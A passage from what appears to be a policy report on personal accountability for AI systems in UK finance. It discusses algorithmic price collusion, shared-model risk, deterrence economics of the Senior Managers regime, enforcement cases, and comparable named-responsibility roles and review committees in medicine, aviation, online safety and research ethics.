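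### Harms that no single manager can see

Both approaches concern one system at a time. Some harms appear only when the systems of several firms interact, and a manager who does everything right at one firm may not notice them.

Tacit collusion between pricing systems is one example. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to charge more than they would under competition and to punish a rival that cut its price. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only when both had adopted it.

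A manager at one of those stations would have seen healthy profits and a system that seemed to work. Buckley and colleagues cite three safeguards from the World Economic Forum: letting the system communicate only for justifiable business purposes, requiring a valid business reason for its decisions, and having people oversee them. They consider these good suggestions but say they may not always be enough.

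There are good reasons to share that doubt. Pricing systems can learn to cooperate from each other's public prices alone, so restricting messages between them would not prevent it. A person who reviewed prices one by one would probably find nothing odd, because "we matched our competitor" is an ordinary reason for a price. A manager could do a little more by cutting a rival's price in a simulation and checking whether the system retaliates, but would have to guess how the rival's real system behaves. A competition authority that can demand data from every firm is much better placed to find out.

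A second kind of harm arises when many firms rely on the same model. Suppose a creditworthy borrower has a 10% chance of being wrongly refused by any one lender. If five lenders use models whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model on the same data, the chance is still 10%, because they all make the same mistake. Real lenders would be somewhere in between, since their data and rules differ. But each lender's error rate would look the same in either case, so its head of lending could not tell that some applicants had been wrongly refused by every lender.

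Managers who each compare the available models and pick the best are acting reasonably, but they may all pick the same one. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one firm on its own.

Mills lists three risks from this kind of dependence. An outage, security breach or decline in quality at one model provider could affect many firms at once. Firms with similar models might all withdraw from the same group of customers. And regulators may not know which firms depend on which models until something goes wrong. He concludes that supervisors cannot see these risks build up by looking "firm by firm".

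He therefore recommends that the FCA develop its own AI tools to monitor the whole market, map shared dependencies and test how firms' systems behave together. He also wants the authorities to agree in advance how they would respond to an AI failure that affects many firms. Named managers could help by reporting which models their firms use and for what. But if every manager took reasonable steps and the harm came from the interaction between their firms' systems, the regulator would have no individual to penalise. Preventing such harm would therefore depend on the regulator's own monitoring.

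## Whether personal accountability changes what firms do

A manager at one firm may not see harms that arise between firms, but someone at TSB could have caught its failure by asking for an updated letter, and someone at Westpac could have caught its failure by comparing two totals. Supporters of manager-responsibility regimes expect managers to check more carefully when they could lose their own income and career over a failure.

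A firm may treat a fine as one more cost. Its shareholders pay, often years after the breach, and by then the executives involved may have collected their bonuses and left. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Financial Stability Board suggested in 2018 that clear individual responsibilities could dispel the idea that fines are a cost of doing business.

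### A manager weighs a bonus against a ban

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard version of the argument in 1968. In his model, breaking a rule is worthwhile if the private gain exceeds the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size.

Suppose the lender with the phone-based credit model could launch it before the end of the year by skipping the comparison between groups of customers. The early launch would earn the lender £5 million and the head of consumer lending a £50,000 bonus. There is a 10% chance that the regulator finds the resulting discrimination and fines them both. Assume each fine is the median since 2013, which Financial Planning Today's *FCA fines could hit their lowest ever level* (2025) gives as £5.62 million for firms and £100,000 for individuals. The other figures are invented.

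The lender's expected fine is 10% of £5.62 million, or £562,000, so on average it gains about £4.4 million by skipping the test. The manager also risks a ban from the industry, which would cost them £1.5 million in future earnings. Their expected loss is 10% of £1.6 million, or £160,000. That is more than three times the bonus, so on average the manager loses money by skipping the test.

| Situation | Manager's expected loss | Does skipping the test pay? |
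|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a fine and a ban | £160,000 | No |
| The same, but insurance pays the fine | £150,000 | No |
| 10% chance of a fine without a ban | £10,000 | Yes |
| Insurance pays the fine and the employer replaces £1.2 million of lost earnings | £30,000 | Yes |
| 1% chance of a fine and a ban | £16,000 | Yes |

Insurance against the fine makes little difference as long as a ban is likely. British rules also bar a firm from insuring anyone against an FCA fine or paying an employee's fine, though insurance can cover legal costs. Stopping a firm from paying people more to accept the risk is much harder. An extra £110,000 would make up for the manager's expected loss after the bonus, and the lender would still be about £4.3 million ahead.

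The result depends most on the chance of enforcement. Skipping the test pays if the manager thinks that chance is below about 3.1% (£50,000 divided by £1.6 million). Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA investigation* puts the share of senior management functions under investigation at any time at about 0.02%. The formula needs the risk to someone who has done something wrong, which this figure doesn't measure because most people holding those functions have done nothing wrong.

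Between 2022 and October 2024, the FCA took action in two cases against senior managers and closed 28 others without action, according to figures the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained under freedom of information law. If the FCA had a 10% chance of finding the discrimination, and always investigated the manager after finding it, the chance of a sanction would be 10% × 2/30, or about 0.7%, and the expected loss would fall to roughly £10,700.

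But an investigation is costly even if it ends without a penalty. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) reports that the FCA investigations closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. If five years under investigation cost the manager £400,000 in missed promotions, the expected loss rises by £40,000 to just over £50,000, about the same as the bonus. Much of the deterrent may therefore come from investigations rather than fines. This is a poor deterrent because a long investigation also harms a manager who did everything right.

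Few managers do this arithmetic. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, and managers may badly misjudge that likelihood. The PRA noted in 2020 that the nervousness around the SMCR's introduction had faded as people got used to the regime. It presented this as good news, but some of the deterrent effect may have weakened too.

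### Individual and corporate liability

In the simplest economic models, it doesn't matter whether the law punishes the firm or the manager. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will reward managers who prevent harm and dismiss those who don't. If the law punishes managers instead, they will demand higher pay for the risk, and the firm again bears the cost.

Real firms and managers differ from these models in ways that can make personal liability useful. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in 1993 that dismissal is usually the worst thing a firm can do to an employee, and that this may not be enough to make people careful. A regulator can go further by banning a banker from similar jobs at other firms.

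Reinier Kraakman argued in 1984 that the law should not rely only on holding managers liable. Managers rarely have enough money to pay for the harm a large company can do, and they cannot spread their risks as shareholders can. They may therefore want much higher pay or avoid worthwhile work. On this view, personal liability is mainly a supplement for cases where penalties on the firm don't work.

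Liability can also discourage people from looking for problems. Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that a company liable for its employees' crimes may monitor them less, because whatever it discovers can be used against it. A manager punished only for faults they knew about would have a similar reason not to test a credit model. The reasonable-steps standard largely avoids this by treating a failure to look as a fault. It works less well for AI, because managers don't yet know which tests a regulator would have expected.

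Some of the best evidence that personal liability changes bankers' behaviour comes from the nineteenth century. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when managers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected part of a household's wealth, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by managers with this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

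The study measured outcomes against a sensible comparison group, but the bankers in it faced a loss whenever their bank failed, whether or not they were at fault. A manager under the SMCR loses nothing unless a regulator investigates and proves a failure to take reasonable steps, so personal accountability could have a much weaker effect today.

### What managers say about the SMCR

The PRA's evaluation is the most detailed official study of the SMCR. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers, individual senior managers and its own supervisors. It also interviewed practitioners and reviewed regulatory data. Of the 117 senior managers who answered the main question, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of 119 firms. Around 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

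Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. That is not a serious problem if the sample was balanced, as the PRA says it was. The bigger problem is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own policy had worked. The PRA acknowledged this and advised "a degree of caution".

The evaluation also cites a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, which asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees' answers are better evidence than their bosses' because employees have less reason to flatter the regulator. But the survey measured impressions, had no comparison group, and covered a changing set of firms.

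The evaluation's data on conduct are less encouraging than its surveys:

- **Pay:** between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they cut the variable pay of someone responsible. The PRA could not confirm that the SMCR had added anything to the effect of its earlier rules on pay.
- **Discipline:** in about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of 16 breaches of the conduct rules by senior managers. With about 7,850 senior functions in existence, that is roughly one breach a year for every 2,200 functions. The PRA called the number of notifications modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to report.
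- **Appointments:** the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts in the year to September 2020 and had never formally rejected one under the regime. Firms withdrew 98, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

The Treasury's evidence has similar limits. Its 2023 call for evidence and 2025 consultation were open to anyone, so the answers came largely from firms and trade bodies with an interest in lighter rules. The Treasury concluded in 2026 that several of the regime's statutory requirements did not further improve governance or conduct, but it was referring to annual certificates and similar paperwork, not personal liability. In its 2025 consultation, it still credited the SMCR with helping to "maintain high standards".

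Academic writing on the SMCR is mostly legal analysis. But because the regime was introduced in stages, researchers could statistically compare complaints or control failures in firms that were already covered with those in firms that were not. Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh studied Australia's BEAR largely through interviews, in which people in the industry described executives taking more care over risk. This supports the idea that accountability increases effort, but it doesn't show whether customers suffered less harm.

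### Executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Researchers have studied a related American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, more thoroughly. Congress passed it in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports and say that they have evaluated its controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

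That summer the SEC also ordered the heads of the largest listed companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts, which let researchers test whether investors valued a personal signature. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no noticeable market reaction, whether or not companies certified on time. Beverly Hirtle studied 42 bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose slightly when they certified. The results may differ because investors learn more from a signature when a company is hard to judge from outside, as banks are.

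Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that, until 2002, companies increasingly inflated their reported profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. This declined after the Act, but companies did more to reach their profit targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives seem to have moved from a practice that had become risky for them to one that was legal but could do the company more harm.

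These findings do not isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also created a new audit regulator and required tests of internal controls, and the scandals had made everyone more careful. Still, a similar shift between methods could happen with AI if a manager who is afraid to answer for a complex model switches to a crude rule that excludes more people but is easier to defend.

The first big prosecution also exposed a weakness in the certification offence. Richard Scrushy, former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, stood trial over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him after he denied knowing about the fraud. The SMCR avoids this weakness because a regulator does not have to prove that the manager knew.

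### Enforcement cases to date

When the PRA fined Carlos Abarca in 2023 over TSB's migration, Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* predicted an "imminent series" of cases against senior managers, but few have followed. According to Allen & Overy's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*, the January 2024 case against Iain Hunter was only the third that either regulator had won against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. There has been at least one more since.

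| Manager | Final decision | Main failing | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | 2018 | Tried to identify a whistleblower | £642,430 |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | 2023 | Did not take reasonable steps over a supplier | £81,620 |
| Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank | 2024 | Broke three conduct rules, including the one on reasonable steps | £118,808 |
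| Jes Staley, again | 2025 | Misled the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein | £1,107,307, with a ban from senior functions |

That makes four cases against three people in more than ten years. The true number may be higher, because the FCA's *2026 fines* (2026) lists several individuals who broke the conduct rules, such as the fund manager Crispin Odey, without showing which of them held a senior management function. The FCA has also decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for not disclosing three matters (Saunders, *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*). That fine was not on the FCA's published list at the end of September 2026.

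Other counts differ because they include different people. Linklaters' *PRA Hambro (Wyelands) fine* describes a £72,000 penalty for George Hambro, a non-executive director of Hunter's bank. He did not hold a senior management function, so he was subject to the conduct rules but not the rules for senior managers.

None of these cases concerns AI, nor do any of the reasons given in the FCA's lists of fines for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. Abarca's case comes closest to doing so. Most of the others are about what an executive told the regulator, and Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes non-disclosure as a clear trend in enforcement. Only Abarca and Hunter were penalised for failing to take reasonable steps. A head of lending asking what might happen if they neglect a credit model therefore has only two cases to learn from, both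 of which were settled.

More cases may follow. According to HSF Kramer, the FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024. Ashurst found that it then opened seven between November 2024 and July 2025, including three into chief executives. But Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) noted in March that the industry was still waiting for an instructive case on the duty of responsibility. It also reported that the FCA would not be too quick to sanction firms that were trying to get AI right.

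Australia's regulators appear never to have disqualified an executive under BEAR, which applied to the large banks for almost six years. No disqualification under FAR seems to have become public either, though that regime is much newer.

### Whether few cases mean success

A low number of enforcement cases is compatible with success, since a perfect deterrent would produce none. According to Latham & Watkins, regulators have acknowledged that the SMCR has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, thought many managers had found their clearer responsibilities "a sobering incentive", but considered it arguable whether firms' cultures had improved.

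The consultancy Bovill reached the opposite conclusion. It obtained figures showing that the FCA had opened 64 investigations under the regime and taken one enforcement action, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. In International Adviser's *Is the Senior Managers Certification Regime fit for purpose*, Bovill argued that closing so many cases without action was not a sign of effective deterrence. This is reasonable, because the FCA should have found few cases worth opening if managers were simply behaving well, but it opened dozens and abandoned most of them.

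New investigations of senior managers would probably have become rarer even if the managers' conduct had not changed, because the FCA had decided to take on fewer cases and finish them faster. It opened 109 investigations into individuals of all kinds in 2022 and 33 in 2024, according to its response to a freedom of information request (FCA, 2025).

Firms still receive large fines for serious control failures, which should have become rare if personal accountability prevented most of them. In 2025 the FCA fined Nationwide £44.1 million, Barclays £39.3 million and Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls or poor management of risk (FCA, 2025). Barclays' failings ran from January 2015 to April 2021, mostly under the SMCR. The FCA's list of fines for 2025 includes none on a manager for these failures.

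This makes the optimistic reading harder to accept as a full explanation, though it doesn't prove that the regime failed. There might have been more such cases without the regime, and a firm can have poor controls without any one manager being at fault. It seems more likely that the regime has made managers somewhat more careful, but that regulators have found cases against them slow and difficult to prove.

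The regime can also affect conduct without enforcement. The PRA describes its approach as led by supervision. After important meetings, its supervisors increasingly write to a firm to ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. For the credit model, they could ask who will compare approval rates between groups of customers, and by when. The manager might do the work because a supervisor will ask about it again in three months, rather than because of a small chance of a fine in five years. This may well be the regime's main effect, but nobody outside the regulators can easily measure it.

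### What accountability costs

A sanction strong enough to stop a bad launch can also stop a good one, because the manager bears a large part of the risk but receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose the head of lending has tested the credit model properly but sees a 5% chance that the regulator will later disagree. The expected loss is £80,000 (5% of £1.6 million), which exceeds the £50,000 bonus. A cautious manager would turn the model down, the lender would lose £5 million, and some people whom the old scorecard rejects would still be unable to borrow.

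It is not clear how often this happens. The FCA told MPs that firms were cautious about self-learning models because somebody was "on the hook", but that caution could be sensible or could mean missed opportunities. Buckley and colleagues cite an official survey from 2019 in which two-thirds of the UK financial firms that responded already used machine learning, so the SMCR had not prevented adoption at the firms it then covered. In the 140 written submissions to the Mills Review, firms wanted clarity about how the rules apply to AI, but Mills reports that none argued for changing the accountability model itself. He also remarks that personal accountability could restrain growth "at all costs", which would be a benefit if, for example, a lender wanted to launch an untested model before the end of the year.

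There is better evidence of wasted paperwork. Firms have to tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule, and many told the Treasury that this covered trivial matters and that they did not know what the regulators did with the information. The government and regulators have more or less conceded the point by planning to halve the regime's burden. By contrast, a lender needs to keep test results for a credit model to run it safely, whether or not a regulator ever asks for them.

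Most firms told the PRA in 2020 that the regime had not stopped them from hiring the people they needed. Some had trouble attracting candidates from information technology and digital services, whom a firm would want in charge of AI. This was partly because their skills were in high demand and partly because they did not know the regime. The PRA had no data to settle whether the SMCR put off outsiders in general. In July 2026 a proposed amendment to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) called for a review of how the rules for senior managers affect recruitment and the country's appeal to international firms.

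One of several replies Buckley and colleagues give to the worry about over-deterrence is that senior managers should share core duties, so that no single person carries all the risk. This fits the PRA's finding that most firms saw individual accountability as compatible with the board's collective responsibility. But sharing duties can weaken the deterrent. If four managers share responsibility for the credit model and each expects a 2.5% chance of a sanction instead of 10%, the expected loss for each falls from £160,000 to £40,000, and skipping the test becomes profitable again. Australian-style joint accountability avoids this if the regulator is willing to pursue all four managers.

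They also want the duties to be proportionate, so that a small firm with a simple system has less to do. The SMCR already takes a firm's size and complexity into account, and most firms in the PRA's survey thought it was proportionate, though smaller ones were less convinced. Ashurst's lawyers suspect, however, that the senior managers now under investigation work mainly at smaller firms. If so, the managers with the fewest staff to help them could face the greatest risk of enforcement. Bovill's earlier figures did not show this pattern. Although decisions could be easier to trace in a small firm, Bovill found only 15 further cases after the SMCR began to apply to smaller firms.

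Their remaining suggestion is to reward good conduct as well as punish bad conduct. Regulators do this to a limited extent by reducing fines for firms and individuals who settle early. The PRA found that firms usually treated managers' responsibilities as one item among many in appraisals, and its data on pay recorded only reductions. There is little evidence yet on whether rewards work better, but the worked example suggests that they could. If the lender paid the £50,000 bonus for a model that passed its tests, regardless of when it launched, the head of lending would gain nothing by skipping the tests, even if the regulator was unlikely to find out.

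## Named responsibility and review committees outside finance

Several other industries already name someone who answers for safety. That person may be a specialist who signs off a particular product, such as one batch of a medicine, or an executive who answers for how a whole organisation runs. The roles differ widely in how much the person must know and what can happen to them after a failure.

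| Role | What the person controls | Qualifications | Sanction on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person, medicines (EU) | Release of each batch | Normally four years' study of pharmacy, chemistry or a similar subject, and two years' practical experience | Suspension, administrative measures or professional discipline, under national law |
| Person responsible for regulatory compliance, medical devices (EU) | Checks before release, technical documents and incident reports | Relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | Depends on national law |
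| Clinical safety officer, health software (England) | Safety assessment of a system | Registered clinician who knows risk management | None in the standards, though a professional regulator could act |
| Accountable manager, aviation (EU and UK) | Funding and management of the whole operation | Little formal training | None specific to the role; the regulator acts mainly against the operator's certificate |
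| Senior manager named to Ofcom, online platforms (UK) | The company's answer to a formal demand for information | None | Fine, or up to two years in prison if the company lies or destroys evidence |
| Responsible corporate officer, food, medicines and devices (US) | Whatever the officer's post gives them power to prevent or correct | None | Fine, or up to a year in prison for a first offence |

### People who certify a product

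A drug maker cannot release a batch of medicine in the EU until a Qualified Person has certified it, as PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), this person must ensure that the firm made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. They record each certification in a register, which inspectors can examine for at least five years. If a batch is faulty, the authorities can immediately identify who certified it.

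One person cannot watch every step of production. Since April 2016, EU guidance known as Annex 16 has let Qualified Persons delegate many checks and rely on the firm's quality systems. But they need "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", according to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*. The PRA expected Carlos Abarca to have similar assurance when he relied on TSB's supplier.

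Under the directive, a country can suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. That threat is much more immediate than an FCA investigation lasting five years, though suspension is hard on someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

The European Parliament approved new medicines rules in November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the reform kept the Qualified Person. The existing directive applies until its replacement takes effect.

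In July 2025 the Commission consulted on a draft annex about AI in drug manufacturing. For tasks that directly affect patient safety or product quality, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI and models that keep learning from these tasks, which would preserve the value of certification because those systems are the hardest to certify.

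The person responsible for regulatory compliance at a medical device maker makes sure that the firm checks its devices before release, keeps their technical documents current, monitors them after sale and reports serious incidents. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents EU member states, describes these duties in *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023). Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a device, so many makers of medical AI need someone in this role.

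The role falls between certifying products and answering for the firm. A company can divide it among several people if it records each person's responsibilities. The EU regulation forbids the company to disadvantage anyone for doing the job properly. However, it leaves penalties to national law and places most of the legal duties on the manufacturer.

The detailed qualification requirements may soon disappear. The Commission proposed removing them on 16 December 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* reports that the Commission also wants to relax the requirement for small firms to have such a person permanently available. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December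 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The same proposal would put software in the lowest risk class unless it informs or drives treatment in serious or critical situations. Makers can generally put devices in that class on the market without an outside assessment. The maker's responsible person would therefore matter more for this software, while the law would set lower training requirements for that person. That seems a poor combination, even if the current rules do burden small companies.

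England's health service has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. The maker and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer. The maker's officer oversees a hazard log, which lists ways the software could harm patients, and a safety case, which argues from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. These documents must be good enough for a hospital to make its own assessment, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The hospital's officer then considers how staff will use the software.

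NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says the standards have produced thousands of trained officers since 2009. But everyone in its 11 focus groups in 2025 identified gaps, including in the governance of AI, and the groups consistently thought the means of enforcing the standards were too weak.

For now, health organisations only have to "have regard to" DCB0129 and DCB0160. Parliament has strengthened the law behind these standards, and since February 2026 a duty to comply can be extended to software suppliers. Future versions of the standards will probably use these powers. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

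### People who answer for an organisation

Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, an airline's accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. The manager does not certify individual flights. Other people take charge of compliance and report to the manager.

Aviation rules expect more technical knowledge from the people responsible for compliance than from the accountable manager. *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* says the accountable manager of an organisation that manages aircraft maintenance needs only "a basic understanding" of the regulation. *CAO.A.035 Personnel requirements*, which covers smaller organisations of this kind, says the people responsible for compliance must have relevant knowledge, background and experience.

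In aviation, the accountable manager is normally the person who runs the organisation. Anyone else in the role needs direct access to the chief executive and control of enough money, according to European guidance quoted in Sofema Aviation Services' *Considerations regarding Management System*. The manager also signs a statement that the operator will follow the rules, according to guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

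A bank's named manager may be held responsible for a system without controlling the budget for monitoring it. Aviation largely avoids this problem by assigning responsibility to someone who can approve the spending. The weakness of this approach is that it carries no specific personal penalty, but an airline that loses its certificate cannot fly, so its chief executive still has a strong reason to take the responsibility seriously.

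The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has much harsher penalties, but for a narrower duty. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from an online platform and require it to name a senior manager who can make sure it complies. If the company fails to comply, the manager commits an offence unless they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the failure. The penalty is a fine, or up to two years in prison if the company gives false information or destroys evidence. The manager has a defence if they did not know the company had named them.

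This makes someone answerable for telling Ofcom the truth about a platform, but not for the platform's safety, which the Act deals with separately. A company commits an offence if it ignores certain Ofcom orders about protecting children, and its officers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence, deliberately overlooked it or caused it through neglect. Since 29 June 2026 the offence has also covered orders about intimate images shared without consent, including realistic fakes.

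The Act covers only some AI. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), it doesn't cover a chatbot if users interact only with the chatbot and the chatbot neither searches several websites nor produces pornography. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close this gap. It also makes it an offence to make or supply tools for creating fake intimate images, and a director who consents to the company's offence is also guilty.

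Ofcom has begun to apply the existing rules to AI. Its October 2026 update, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, covers its investigation involving Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

Nobody seems to have prosecuted a named manager under the Act. City AM's *Tech bosses behind bars?* argued that the chances of prison were "vanishingly slim". In New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026), the lawyer Henrietta Ronson pointed out that many of the people who make the relevant decisions live outside the UK.

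Ofcom has a similar problem with companies. Griffiths (2026) reports in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by October 2026. The fines totalled more than £7 million, but only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them. Most of Ofcom's early cases concerned small overseas services, so the record is a poor guide to how a large company with British offices would respond.

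### Convicting an officer without proving fault

American food and drug law goes furthest in holding individuals liable. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, who managed a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. The Court reasoned that someone with a responsible share in supplying drugs could guard against bad ones, while the public could not.

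*United States v. Park* (1975) shows how far this responsibility extends. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. The Court allowed a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation.

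In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a national salmonella outbreak. Both had pleaded guilty. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but the judges also cited their failure to deal with known risks on their farms.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine could apply to an executive whose company sells AI diagnostic software, since the same statute covers medical devices. Arguing that nobody could have predicted what the model would do would probably not show that the executive was powerless, because the executive could have kept the software off the market. Under the SMCR, by contrast, the regulator would have to show what a reasonable manager would have done differently.

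Supporters of the American approach can say that it removes the incentive to remain ignorant. But it also punishes executives who did everything they reasonably could, which may drive careful people out of the job. Prosecutors limit this by choosing which cases to bring, so how often it happens depends heavily on their policy. A May 2025 executive order called offences that require no proof of a guilty mind "generally disfavored". The doctrine remains law, but such prosecutions are probably less likely for now.

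### Which role suits an AI system

A version of an AI model is like a batch of medicine in that a firm can identify it, test it before release and withdraw it. A specialist could certify each weekly version of the credit model and record it in a register. If an applicant complained, the lender could then look up who had certified the version used to refuse them.

It is less clear what the specialist would certify. A Qualified Person compares a batch with a specification that a regulator has approved. No regulator has set an acceptable rate of wrong refusals for credit models, so the specialist would have to choose a standard as well as apply it. A model that works well at one lender may also fail at another with different customers, whereas a batch of tablets has the same contents in every hospital that buys it.

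Certification can cover the rules for changing a model as well as its first version, which makes updates less of an obstacle. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices agree in advance which later changes they may make and how they will test them, much as the SEC did for Nasdaq's order type.

Many failures also come from how people use a system. A lender might ignore complaints, cut the team that monitors refusals or use the model for loans it was not designed to assess. A certificate from the maker would not prevent these failures, but an executive who answers for the whole organisation, as an airline's accountable manager does, is much better placed to prevent them.

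AI therefore seems to need both kinds of role, and health software in England comes closest to providing them. One officer assesses the product at the maker, and another assesses its use at the hospital. Neither has the accountable manager's control of money, so a clinical safety officer may correctly identify a hazard but be unable to pay for the staff needed to deal with it.

Separating the roles also helps to decide how much a named manager needs to understand. The product roles require a scientific, clinical or regulatory background, while the executives who answer for organisations need little formal training but have more power. A bank that gives one person both jobs may end up with a specialist who cannot stop a profitable launch, or an executive who signs test results they cannot assess.

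### What research ethics boards reveal about committees

Research ethics boards have reviewed studies on humans for decades, so they offer more evidence about review by committee than company AI ethics boards do. In the United States, where they are called institutional review boards, federal rules require at least five members. At least one must have mainly non-scientific interests, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. A board can reject a study, require changes to it, or stop it once it is under way.

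The institution's managers can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has rejected. An AI review committee with a veto could work the same way.

A study of primary care clinics shows how differently boards can treat the same proposal. Lee Green and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, sought permission to run one low-risk study at 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA):

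- One site exempted the study from review.
- Ten gave it a quicker, expedited review.
- Thirty-one required a full review.
- One rejected it as too risky.

The researchers spent about 4,680 staff hours on the approvals over 19 months, or roughly 109 per site. Two sites insisted on changes that directly increased the risk to participants. Different local conditions could justify some variation, but hardly decisions that ranged from exemption to rejection. An AI supplier whose product went to 43 hospital committees might have a similar experience.

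Since January 2020, American rules have reduced the repetition by requiring most federally funded studies that involve several American institutions to use a single board. This should make decisions more consistent within a study, but a mistake by that board then affects every site. Hospitals or small lenders that shared an AI review committee would face the same trade-off.

There is much less evidence on whether the boards protect anyone. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards in 2011 and found plenty of evidence that the boards varied, but little on whether review made participants safer. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that the government examine how to measure the boards' effectiveness. The boards' supporters can fairly point to the abuses that led to their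 creation, such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. But preventing such abuse is a different task from judging thousands of ordinary proposals well.

### Hospital AI committees

Many American hospitals now have a committee for AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* asks organisations to:

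- set policies and a formal governance structure for AI;
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate;
- secure their data and limit its use;
- keep monitoring how well each tool works;
- report safety incidents confidentially;
- assess risks and bias; and
- train staff.

The structure should include people with technical expertise and keep the hospital's board informed. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. The guidance also does not require a named individual to answer to a regulator for each system.

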